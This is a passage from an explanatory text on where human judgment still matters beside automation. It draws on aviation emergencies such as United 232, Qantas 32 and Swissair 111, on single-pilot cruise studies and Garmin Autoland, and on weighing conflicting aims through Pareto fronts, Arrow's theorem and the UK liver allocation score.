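A check can reduce total harm only if it is accurate enough to make up for the time it takes. In the hospital example, suppose a miss causes 20 units of harm, a false alarm causes 1, and the time spent checking an alert counts as 0.1. The table compares four ways of handling the 1,080 alerts.

| Policy | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Cost of checking | Total |
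|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alert | 1,800 | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Act on every alert | 0 | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| A good checker, who recognises 90% of true alerts and 90% of false ones | 180 | 99 | 108 | 387 |
| A hasty checker, who recognises 50% of true alerts and 90% of false ones | 900 | 99 | 108 | 1,107 |

The good checker cuts the harm by more than half. The hasty one dismisses just as many false alerts but also half the true ones, which is worse than obeying the software every time. Counting only the false alerts each person dismissed would not reveal this difference. A hospital also has to count the true alerts its staff dismissed, which requires searching patients' records, as Slight and colleagues did.

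To check an alert well, a person needs evidence that the machine has not already used, such as a patient's history or a second radar picture, and enough time to weigh it. Extra skill helps little without that evidence, so a working data link might have done more to protect the Tornado than a more alert crew. When time is too short or people must coordinate their responses, designers do better to choose in advance which mistake to risk and train everyone to respond the same way.

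## Acting when conditions depart from the plan

Once a crew has decided that an alert is true, they usually follow a procedure. Sometimes the procedure does not fit what has happened, or no procedure exists. The third role that people keep is working out what to do in these cases.

### Ordinary variation, poor fits and new problems

Most departures from a plan are routine, as when a storm blocks the route or a controller changes the runway. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report for the FAA, notes that only 12% of flights keep exactly to the path and heights of a standard arrival route. It also cites an American Airlines finding that 42% of flights met weather, traffic or equipment problems that called for some change to standard procedures. Controllers order some of these changes, so the figures show how often plans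 change but are weak evidence of how often a pilot's judgment keeps an aircraft safe.

A harder case is a known failure whose procedure does not quite fit. In 2017, one of the four engines on an Air France A380 broke apart in cruise. The flight management system calculated that the aircraft could hold its speed at 34,600 feet on the other three. Descending was the right response, but the calculated altitude was too high because it left out the extra drag from the wrecked engine, and the aircraft kept slowing down. The captain descended in steps until the speed held, at 29,000 feet, and then went down to 27,000 to spare the engines.

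The hardest case is a wholly new problem, for which the crew has no procedure to adjust. Only this case fully requires what Rasmussen called knowledge-based performance. Sarter and colleagues extend his rule-based level to include adjusting procedures, because a pilot who adjusts a rule must first notice that the situation differs from the one the rule was written for.

### Fourteen accidents that could have been worse

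To see what crews contribute, Sarter and colleagues analysed 14 airliner accidents from 1988 to 2018 that ended better than expected. They found most of them in an FAA database of lessons from accidents and in the airmanship awards of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American pilots' union. They listed everything the crews did beyond routine flying and following checklists, and sorted these actions into adaptations of rules and solutions to new problems.

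Sarter and colleagues looked for crews who rescued their flights, so their study cannot show how often crews do so. They also state that they left the crews' mistakes out of the analysis. Some of those mistakes were serious. On American Airlines Flight 1400, investigators found that the crew had prolonged an engine fire by interrupting an emergency checklist for tasks that could have waited. On Air Transat Flight 236, the pilots noticed that the right wing was short of fuel and moved fuel across from the left. The right side had a leak, so they lost that fuel too. Both engines eventually stopped over the Atlantic, and the pilots glided for 19 minutes to a runway in the Azores.

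In its one comparison with failures, the report compares three of the 14 accidents, in which both engines lost power, with two crashes that also began with a loss of engine power. In one of these crashes, TransAsia Flight 235 in 2015, one engine failed just after take-off and the crew shut down the working one, and 43 of the 58 people on board died. The successful crews communicated better and stayed calmer. But the five flights also differed in altitude, aircraft and distance from an airport, and five cases are too few to separate these influences.

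### United 232: steering with the engines

In July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet when its tail engine broke apart. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which moved the control surfaces. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered the loss of all three so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it.

The crew first tried to shut down the broken engine, but its throttle and fuel lever had jammed, so they cut off the fuel with a valve meant for use in fires. Meanwhile the aircraft was rolling to the right, although the first officer was holding the controls fully to the left. The captain, Alfred Haynes, reduced power on the left engine, and the wings levelled.

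This gave the crew a way to steer. More thrust on one side turns and banks an aircraft towards the other side. More thrust from both wing engines tends to raise the nose, because the engines hang below the aircraft's centre of gravity. Haynes tried to restore hydraulic pressure with a back-up generator but failed, and the airline's maintenance engineers had no suggestions. Denny Fitch, an instructor travelling as a passenger, then came forward and took over the throttles.

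The aircraft kept pitching slowly up and down. Fitch learned by feel to add power as the nose dropped and reduce it as the nose rose. The aircraft tended to turn right, so the crew flew a series of right-hand turns towards Sioux City, Iowa. They reached the runway at about 215 knots, sinking at 1,620 feet per minute. The right wing dropped at about 100 feet. The aircraft struck the ground, rolled over and burned, but 185 of the 296 people on board survived.

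US investigators later had other DC-10 pilots attempt the same thing in a simulator and concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft safely on a runway, and that the manoeuvre involved too many unknowns to teach. This strongly suggests that the crew did better than any existing procedure or autopilot could have. An autopilot flies by moving the control surfaces, which no longer moved on this aircraft.

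The crew's solution was less improvised than it looks. Fitch had read about a Japanese airliner that lost its hydraulics in 1985, wondered whether throttles alone could control an aircraft, and practised it in a simulator. When a Scandinavian Airlines jet lost both engines in 1991, a captain travelling on board used a checklist he had once written for himself, because the airline's own gave no speeds or flap settings for that case. In both accidents an individual had foreseen a problem that the organisation had not. Haynes ranked luck first among the reasons people survived. It was a clear day over flat farmland, and the hospitals and emergency services were changing shifts, which doubled the staff on hand.

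### Qantas 32: choosing which procedures to ignore

On 4 November 2010 a Qantas A380 was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when a turbine disc broke loose in one of its four engines. Fragments tore through the left wing and damaged the fuel system, the brakes, the flaps and the controls of a second engine. The aircraft's monitoring system, which lists each fault with the procedure for handling it, displayed messages about more than 50 failures.

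The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew circled near the airport for about 50 minutes while they worked through the list. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, because two senior captains were carrying out checks. The captain flew while the others dealt with the messages, and one of them went into the cabin to look at the wing.

He looked out of a cabin window and saw fuel pouring from the left wing. The crew were getting several messages that the wings were out of balance and that they should open valves to move fuel from the heavy right wing to the light left one. That procedure was correct for an ordinary imbalance, but the pilots understood that the left wing was light because it was leaking, and they left the valves shut. The Air Transat crew had faced almost the same choice nine years earlier.

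The crew then had to work out whether the aircraft could stop on the runway. It was 50 tons over its maximum landing weight, with weakened brakes, and the landing software could not calculate a stopping distance. The crew noticed that the software was set for a wet runway. They knew the runway was dry, so they changed the setting, and the software calculated that the aircraft would stop with 330 feet to spare. For the approach, they set two engines to equal thrust and controlled the speed with a third. The autopilot disconnected twice, the second time at about 800 feet, and the captain flew the rest of the approach by hand. The aircraft stopped 150 metres from the end of the runway, and none of the 469 people on board reported an injury.

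The software did most of the arithmetic here. The pilots added two facts, a leaking wing and a dry runway, and an understanding of why they mattered. A camera and a weather feed could supply the facts, but the understanding is harder to write down in advance because the damage could have combined in many other ways.

### Qantas 72: a fault in the software

Sometimes the automation itself departs from the plan. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send false readings. The most important was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A large angle is a sign of an impending stall, and the flight control computers respond by lowering the nose.

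The designers had protected the aircraft against a bad reading in this way:

1. If all three units agreed, the computers used the average of the first two.
2. If the first or second unit differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored the new values and used a stored one for 1.2 seconds.
3. They then went back to live readings.

This works for a single false spike but fails if a second arrives 1.2 seconds after the first, a case nobody had designed for. The computers accepted the false value and pitched the aircraft down.

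The autopilot had already disconnected, and the crew were hearing warnings that they were flying both too slowly and too fast. The captain had seen the speed and altitude on his display jump about, so he judged it unreliable and flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments. Two minutes after the first false data, the nose dropped 8.4 degrees and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The pilots returned to their altitude within 20 seconds. About two and a half minutes later, the nose dropped again, less violently. The captain kept flying by hand so he could react faster to any third dive, descended in wide, cautious turns, and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

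Twelve people were seriously injured and 107 had minor injuries, many because the dive threw them around the cabin. The crew could not have prevented the first dive because they had no warning of it. It is also hard to say what would have happened without them, as nobody has published an analysis of how the flight would have gone if they had done nothing. The case is better evidence about redundancy than about the value of the crew. Three sensors and a voting rule protected the aircraft only against the failure patterns the rule's designers had considered, much like the two identical units on Ariane 5.

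### US Airways 1549: a shared landing

People may work with automation in an emergency instead of taking over from it. In the landing on the Hudson River in January 2009, the captain and the flight control system depended on each other. The captain chose the river, and the system steadied the glide. The system needed electricity, but the engines that normally supplied it had failed. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, within seconds of the bird strike and long before the checklist reached that step. Accident investigators considered this critical because it kept the stall protections working until the plane reached the water.

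The checklist was written for a double engine failure at high altitude, with time to restart, but the crew had only about three and a half minutes. In simulator tests afterwards, some pilots who turned back the moment the engines failed did reach a runway. When investigators added 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the attempt failed. A machine that detected the failure at once might therefore have had an option that the captain did not. All 155 people on board survived, so the comparison does not count against his decision, but it shows that people need time to reach a good one.

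Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected*, studied this flight together with the two Qantas flights and both fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA chose these cases, which are less one-sided than a list of rescues. They conclude that experienced crews made well-timed and effective decisions, and that time pressure and heavy workload made responses worse. They also read 20 reports that pilots had filed about less dramatic malfunctions. In several of these, the standard checklist worked. A recurring difficulty was knowing when to stop diagnosing a fault and start planning to land somewhere else. They describe their inferences as somewhat speculative because these go beyond what the accident reports state.

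### Ventilating patients by hand

Clinicians adapt in the same way. In the summer of 1952, a polio epidemic filled the Blegdam Hospital in Copenhagen with patients too weak to breathe. The hospital had only seven breathing machines, all of which worked by changing the air pressure around the chest. Of the first 31 patients treated with these machines, 27 died.

The patients' blood contained a lot of bicarbonate, which the hospital's doctors thought was a separate chemical disturbance. Bjørn Ibsen, an anaesthetist, thought it meant that the machines were moving too little air for the patients to breathe out enough carbon dioxide. He had a surgeon open the windpipe of a 12-year-old girl, put in a tube and squeezed air into her lungs from a rubber bag, as anaesthetists did in operating theatres. She improved, and the hospital then recruited about 1,500 students, who squeezed bags in shifts,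 day and night, for dozens of patients at a time. The share of such patients who died fell from almost nine in ten to less than half.

Ibsen reinterpreted a measurement and applied a known technique in a new setting. The manual squeezing was a stopgap that mechanical ventilators soon replaced. Similarly, after United 232, NASA landed an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, in 1995 using software that steered by engine thrust alone, although airlines did not adopt the software. Once people have solved a new problem, engineers can often write the solution down, and the human role shifts to problems nobody has met yet.

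### Where pilots may still be needed

Sarter and colleagues expect four kinds of situation to require pilots for the foreseeable future:

- **Hidden physical faults** that suddenly cause major damage, as on Qantas 32, where somebody must find out what still works.
- **Hidden software faults**, as on Qantas 72.
- **"N+1" problems**, named after the idea that however many failures designers list, there will be another. United 232 is the example.
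- **Floods of alerts**, in which one failure sets off dozens of messages and somebody must decide which of them matter.

The N+1 argument is the strongest of the four arguments because nobody can list every case, but it does not show that a person would solve the unlisted ones. The argument about alert floods is weaker, since designers created the floods and could build systems that trace many messages to one cause. Cameras could meet part of the need for visual inspection.

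Part of the forecast also relies on a 2021 article that listed what AI lacked at the time, including common sense and an understanding of cause and effect, so that part may already be out of date.

### Variability as a source of safety

This work reflects a wider dispute about how to study safety. Investigators traditionally look for what went wrong and try to stop it from happening again, often by making people's behaviour more uniform. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this Safety-I. He proposes adding Safety-II, the study of why work usually goes well. He argues that it goes well because people continually adjust to the conditions they meet, so making their behaviour more uniform could remove adjustments that keep the system safe.

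*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), argues that aviation collects a great deal of data on the few flights that go wrong and almost none on what people did during the millions that went right. The report presents this as the reverse of a mistake from the Second World War, when the military wanted to armour bombers where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the other places, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Pilots and controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that they rarely report what they do to make flights go right, which they see as simply doing the job.

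The same event can count as a failure or a success. Sarter and colleagues take an example from the work of Sidney Dekker, a co-author. A pilot forgets which altitude the controller has cleared and asks the other pilot, who remembers. An error count would include the memory lapse, but someone observing the whole crew would see that it did no harm because there were two pilots.

Variability is hard to praise because a useful adaptation and a dangerous shortcut can look alike beforehand. The Air Inter crew near Strasbourg departed from procedure by omitting calls and checks, and the Qantas 32 crew did so by leaving the fuel valves shut. If researchers call the first an error and the second resilience only because of how the flights ended, they have explained nothing. Holbrook and colleagues criticise existing classifications for confusing good behaviour with good outcomes in this way. The better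 test is whether the crew had a reason, at the time, to think the rule did not apply, as the Qantas pilots did because they had seen the leak.

### 157,000 interventions for each accident

Observers in airline cockpits found that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, Holbrook and Null (2023) use this figure to answer a common argument that flying would be safer without pilots because human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents. Uber, for example, suggested in 2016 that air taxis would be safest when fully autonomous.

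Ten years of worldwide data on airline jets give roughly one accident for every 629,000 flights. The calculation then runs:

- flights with a managed malfunction, per accident: 629,000 × 0.20 = 125,800
- accidents involving human error, per accident: 0.80
- managed malfunctions per error-related accident: 125,800 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 157,000

The answer to Uber is sound. A list of accidents includes only those that people failed to prevent, so it cannot show whether people make flying safer on balance. Using the upper figure of 80% is also cautious, because a smaller share of error would make the ratio larger, about 210,000 at 60%.

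But 157,000 is not the number of accidents that pilots prevented for each one they helped to cause. Many malfunctions are minor, and the aircraft would have landed safely if the crew had ignored them or if a computer had followed the checklist. To get from interventions to prevented accidents, one has to multiply by the share of interventions without which the aircraft would have crashed:

accidents prevented per error-related accident = 157,000 × share that prevented a crash

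| Share of interventions that prevented a crash | Accidents prevented per error-related accident |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 157 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16 |

The conclusion depends entirely on that share, which nobody has measured. If it is one in a thousand, pilots prevent far more accidents than they are involved in. If it is one in a million, they are involved in about six times as many accidents as they prevent by managing malfunctions, although they also prevent some in other ways, such as by avoiding storms.

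The inputs are also rough. One of the two sources for the 80% is a magazine article about the US Navy, whose flying is very different from an airline's. "Human error" can include mistakes by mechanics and controllers, who would remain if the pilots left. The useful comparison for a designer is between pilots and a particular replacement, which would manage some malfunctions and introduce errors of its own. ALPA's *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024) argues, much as NASA does, that pilots routinely handle hazards nobody notices or records. ALPA is a pilots' union and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the data do leave out such hazards.

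### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. They argue that cockpits are already automated enough to allow this, given some new equipment and training. EASA commissioned a study of whether it would be as safe as present practice. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, June 2025) presents the results.

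The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry and surveyed European pilots. They also ran two simulator experiments, one on sleep, fatigue and boredom in an A320 and one on normal flight and system failures in an A350. In their version of the scheme, the second pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed. Zon and Roelen then went through a list of events, from a sick passenger to a fire, and asked what would change with one pilot at the controls.

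A pilot can usually tell when a colleague has fallen ill. In a 1971 experiment, one pilot pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and the other took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could detect incapacitation as well as another pilot can. Eye trackers may struggle with sunglasses and changing light, and a system that monitors for unusual inputs gets little data during cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but cargo flights often have no flight attendants.

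In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilot who is off duty and sleeping may also be slow to help when woken, since earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask.

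**Cross-checking.** Two pilots can catch each other's mistakes. In a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. Sarter and colleagues describe another simulator study, in which a lone pilot forgot to lower the wheels and crashed on landing. Pilots in two-person crews made similar mistakes, but their colleagues caught them. Two pilots can still miss a problem. In a third study, a warning light showed that two speed readings disagreed. Only 67% of two-pilot crews noticed the light before an alarm sounded, compared with 56% of crews with one pilot resting and 33% of pilots on their own.

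Some results favoured the manufacturers. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, and the experiment found no effect of grogginess on performance. Both results are weak evidence. Zon and Roelen warn that few pilots took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Also, the rested pilot had already been awake and in the cockpit for a few minutes when the fire started.

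The researchers conclude that nobody can currently show that cruising with one pilot is as safe as cruising with two. This is a weaker claim than saying that one-pilot cruising is dangerous, but it is enough for a regulator to refuse the change, because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants it. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they are developing to detect incapacitation and support a lone pilot, so the study assessed the idea without much of the equipment meant to make it safe.

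Pilots' unions oppose the idea. ALPA argued in 2019 that earlier cuts in crew size had reduced the redundancy in the cockpit, whereas flying with a single pilot would eliminate it. That is right for an aircraft with only one pilot on board, but less clearly so for the cruise proposal, in which a second pilot is asleep nearby. European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so the dispute is partly about how much longer one pilot can safely fly alone. According to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025), the project consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer as well as the European and international pilots' associations. The subject was so sensitive that EASA kept the researchers away from public conferences.

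Sarter and colleagues add that in half of the 14 accidents they studied, two pilots were not enough, and the crew relied on others who happened to be on board. How they chose the accidents probably exaggerates that share. Still, it is hard to imagine one person on United 232 or Qantas 32 flying the aircraft, working out what had broken and talking to the ground.

### A machine that lands when the pilot cannot

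Garmin Autoland is the best evidence that automation can handle some emergencies without a pilot. The FAA first approved it in 2020, for a small private aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport based on distance, weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, and broadcasts its plan over the radio in a synthetic voice. Then it flies the approach, lowers the wheels, lands, brakes and stops the engine.

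In the automatic landing system's first real emergency, a King Air flight over Colorado, both pilots were conscious and chose to leave it engaged. The landing shows that the system can do the whole job outside a test. The pilots also judged it the safer option while they could still have taken over.

Like other safe stops, Autoland works without identifying the emergency, because landing soon at a suitable airport is the right response to a heart attack, fainting or a loss of cabin pressure. This makes the system a serious objection to the N+1 argument.

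Autoland, however, depends on conditions that were missing in the accidents in this section. It needs control surfaces it can move, and United 232 had lost the use of them. It needs reliable sensors, and false readings caused the emergency on Qantas 72. After Air Transat 236 ran out of fuel, Autoland could not have relied on engine power to reach the runway. A version for airliners would have had a better chance on Southwest Airlines Flight 1380 in 2018, which lost one engine but remained controllable and within reach of several airports. Even there, the captain flew more slowly than the checklist's emergency descent speed because the airframe was shaking, and used a smaller flap setting because she doubted that she could control the aircraft with the standard one.

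During one-pilot cruising, an automatic landing system could land the aircraft if incapacitation left nobody able to fly it. It would do much less to make up for the loss of a second pilot's cross-checking. The lone pilot who chose the wrong airport in the European experiment was awake and responding normally, so a system that activates only when the pilot stops responding would not have intervened.

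## Choosing between aims that conflict

Garmin Autoland takes distance, weather and runway length into account when it picks an airport, so its designers had to decide how much extra distance a longer runway is worth. Weighing conflicting aims like these is the fourth role that people keep.

### Four brackets

Suppose an engineer needs a bracket to hold a pump inside an aircraft. Four designs are strong enough, but they differ in weight and price.

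| Bracket | Weight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 kg | $50 |
| B | 1.5 kg | $80 |
| C | 1.2 kg | $140 |
| D | 1.4 kg | $110 |

All four are on the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on for one aim without losing on another. A fifth bracket weighing 1.6 kg and costing $90 would not be on the front, because B is both lighter and cheaper. Software can discard that bracket without a dollar value for weight saved, but it needs one to choose among the other four.

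The usual method is a weighted sum, which converts weight into money:

total = price + (value of saving a kilogram × weight)

| Value of saving a kilogram | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | **$130** | $140 | $188 | $166 |
| $100 | $250 | **$230** | $260 | $250 |
| $250 | $550 | $455 | **$440** | $460 |

Going from A to B saves 0.5 kg for $30, or $60 per kilogram. Going from B to C saves 0.3 kg for $60, or $200 per kilogram. So A is best if saving a kilogram is worth less than $60, B is best between $60 and $200, and C is best above $200.

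D never has the lowest total. Going from B to D costs $300 per kilogram saved, so it is worthwhile only to someone who values a kilogram at more than $300. That person would do better still by going on to C, because the next 0.2 kg costs only $150 per kilogram. D comes closest when a kilogram is valued at $200, and even then its total is $10 above the lowest.

D may still be the right choice. If the bracket can weigh at most 1.4 kg, D is the cheapest option allowed, and if the budget is $120, D is the lightest option the engineer can afford. The weighted sum never selects D, whatever value the engineer puts on a kilogram, because that value is the same for every kilogram. Under a weight limit, the last 0.1 kg cut to meet the limit matters far more than the next 0.1 kg.

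### What an optimiser needs from a person

An optimiser can find the Pareto front and add up the totals, but a person has to decide which aims count and how much of one to give up for another. The engineer can do this before the search, by putting a value or a limit on an aim, or afterwards, by choosing from the front. Choosing afterwards takes longer but can be easier, because few people know how much saving a kilogram matters to them until they see what they would have to give up for it.

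An engineer can use data to estimate how much more fuel an aircraft will burn over its life for each extra kilogram, and what that fuel will cost. But somebody still has to decide whether to count the carbon emissions, and at what price.

People often avoid the full comparison by satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. An engineer who wants a bracket under 1.6 kg and $100 can take B and stop looking. Cummings argues that under time pressure, a robust solution that can be reached quickly is often preferable to an optimal one, which takes longer to compute and may rest on wrong assumptions. Someone still has to choose the limits. If the engineer wants a bracket under 1.3 kg at the same price, none of the four qualifies, and the engineer has to relax one of the limits.

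### When a team has to choose

Members of a design team may rank the options differently. Suppose three people vote on brackets A, B and C.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A | B | C |
| Structural engineer | B | C | A |
| Project manager | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each option loses to another in a majority vote.

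In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have similar problems. If there are at least two people and three options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
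- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Engineers disagree about whether Arrow's theorem limits design. George Hazelrigg, beginning in 1996, and Maarten Franssen, in 2005, held that it applies to every problem with several criteria or several decision makers. On this view, weight and price are like two voters who rank the brackets in opposite orders. In *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999), Scott and Antonsson argue that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design. They argue that combining criteria differs from combining votes because engineers can compare how strongly they prefer one thing to another, while the theorem uses only the order of preferences.

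For a single engineer, the bracket example supports Scott and Antonsson's argument. Once the engineer sets a price per kilogram, the totals rank all the brackets consistently, and removing C doesn't change the totals for A or B.

Whether a team's votes form a circle depends on what the members disagree about. Suppose three people all use the weighted sum but value a kilogram at $40, $100 and $250. The person with the middle value will be in the majority in any vote between two brackets, so the group's ranking will match that person's and B will win. The project manager's ranking in the earlier vote can't come from this formula, because preferring C to A requires a value above $112.50 and preferring A to B requires one below $60. A team with an odd number of members can therefore avoid a circle by agreeing to use the formula and voting on the value of a kilogram. With a third aim, such as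 noise, the members would have two values to disagree about, and their votes could form a circle again.

Many engineers instead compare designs two at a time and count the wins. *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs* (Dym, Wood and Scott, 2002) shows that this gives the same results as the Borda count, a voting method that, with three options, gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. The method breaks Arrow's third condition. Suppose three engineers rank three brackets in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. If the team then drops C, which nobody ranked first, A beats B by three votes to two.

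Dym and colleagues accept that losing this condition is devastating in theory but doubt that it matters as much in practice. The points for C may even be useful information, because two engineers ranked A below C and so may strongly dislike A. But the method also lets someone who wants B to win help B by adding a bracket that nobody will choose.

### The price of a minute

Airlines use a weighted sum on most flights. Flying faster saves time but burns more fuel, so the pilots enter a number called the cost index into the flight management system:

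cost index = cost of a minute of flight ÷ cost of a kilogram of fuel

Suppose each minute of flight costs an airline $30 in crew pay, maintenance and missed connections, and fuel costs $1 per kilogram. The cost index is then 30, so saving a minute is worth up to 30 kg of fuel. (Manufacturers use different units.) If flying faster would save six minutes and burn an extra 240 kg, it would burn 40 kg for each minute saved, so the aircraft should fly at the slower speed. If a late arrival would make many passengers miss their connections, the airline might put the cost of a minute at $50, and the faster speed would then be worth the extra fuel. An index of zero gives the flight that burns the least fuel.

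Limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum fuel reserve protect safety, which the cost index does not include. These limits apply however much the airline wants to save time. This arrangement works well because airlines make the same choice thousands of times and know roughly what time and fuel cost them.

### Swissair 111

Such limits are harder to set when both aims concern safety. On the night of 2 September 1998, Swissair Flight 111 was flying from New York to Geneva with 229 people on board when the pilots noticed an unusual smell and then smoke in the cockpit. They thought it came from the air conditioning. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* describes what followed.

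| Minutes after the smell | Event |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | The pilots make an urgency call and ask to divert |
| 5.0 | They decide on Halifax, about 56 nautical miles away |
| 10.3 | They decide to dump fuel before landing |
| 13.5 | The autopilot disconnects and other systems begin to fail |
| 14.1 | They declare an emergency |
| 20.7 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilots wanted to land soon in case the smoke thickened. They also wanted to land safely, which meant losing height, preparing the cabin, working through a checklist and dumping fuel to get down to the aircraft's normal landing weight. The first officer asked the captain whether they should turn south to dump fuel or go and land. They turned south while still within about 25 miles of the airport, and everyone on board died.

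The pilots did not know that a fire was spreading above the ceiling, where the aircraft had no detectors and was not required to have any. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* found that the crew could not have landed safely even if they had started down at the time of the urgency call. Before the investigation ended, the newspaper report *SWISSAIR* (Koring, 2000) had described simulations in which the pilots might have landed at Halifax if they had begun an emergency descent immediately.

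According to *TSB Report on Swiss Air 111*, a forum post that quotes the investigators, the autopilot would have disconnected about five miles from the runway on the fastest possible descent. The flight recorders would have stopped with the aircraft about 700 feet above the runway. It would have reached the start of the runway 36 seconds later at the earliest, with its systems failing, and needed about 35 more seconds to land and stop. The calculation starts from the urgency call, so it does not rule out a landing if the crew had diverted at the first smell.

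So neither of the first officer's options would have saved the flight. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada considered the crew's preparations consistent with their not knowing about the fire. They still would not have known about it if they had had a better way of weighing speed against preparation. They also had no procedure that called for hurrying their preparations for a possible emergency landing. Since the accident, manufacturers and airlines have changed checklists and issued new guidance on smoke. A rule to head for the nearest suitable airport whenever the source of smoke is unknown would cause some needless diversions, but the people writing the rule can weigh that drawback calmly beforehand.

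### Strokes and bleeds

Medical treatments often reduce one danger and increase another. Atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, can lead to blood clots that cause strokes. Drugs that reduce clotting prevent many of these strokes but make serious bleeding more likely. The following figures, for 1,000 patients over a year, are invented to show the calculation.

| | Strokes | Serious bleeds |
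|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 40 | 10 |
| With the drug | 15 | 25 |

The drug prevents 25 strokes and causes 15 bleeds, so it does more good than harm if a stroke is more than 0.6 times as bad as a bleed (15 ÷ 25). For a group at lower risk, the drug might cut strokes only from 8 to 3 while causing the same 15 extra bleeds. A stroke would then have to be more than three times as bad as a bleed for the drug to do more good than harm.

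Software can estimate a patient's risks of stroke and bleeding, probably better than most doctors can. But two patients with identical risks may reasonably choose differently. One may have watched a parent live with a disabling stroke, and the other may have nearly died of a bleeding ulcer. Each can decide how much weight to give each risk, because neither decision takes anything away from the other patient.

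### The UK liver score

Patients who need the same donated organ can't each decide how to weigh the conflicting aims in allocating it. About 700 people in the UK are waiting for a liver, and 69 died waiting in the year before the article, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*.

Until 2018, the local transplant centre usually received the first offer of a liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient. The health service then introduced a national scheme based on a Transplant Benefit Score, which combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor. The score is how much longer the patient is predicted to live with the liver than without a transplant, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the scheme aims both to gain more years of life from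 the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

These aims can conflict, and a technical decision affected the balance between them. The score counts only the first five years after a transplant, because the developers did not have longer follow-up data readily available. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without one and 15 with one. The transplant would give the younger patient 37.5 more years and the older patient 14.3, but if only the first five years count, the gains are 2.5 and 4.3.

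| | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit over a lifetime | 37.5 years | 14.3 years |
| Benefit within five years | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |

The younger patient gains far more over a lifetime but gets the lower score. The scheme's models give similar results for patients at the Edinburgh transplant unit, where the two age groups were about equally ill. The table shows the median predictions.

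| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Survival with a transplant is almost the same for both groups, so the score mostly measures how soon patients would die without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues make this point in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* and add that a patient group warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

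A liver specialist told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh data support the weaker claim that many younger patients had to become critically ill before they got priority. BBC News reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that such decisions are difficult and that the system saves lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved more lives than the one it replaced, but suspect that some of the improvement came from sharing livers nationally.

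### Written weights or case-by-case judgment

The strongest argument for a score like this is that it applies the same weights to everyone and that outsiders can inspect them. A doctor choosing between two patients may weigh the same factors differently each time, and outsiders may be unable to check how the doctor decided. Narayanan and colleagues write that doctors traditionally made transplant decisions without much formal reasoning or accountability.

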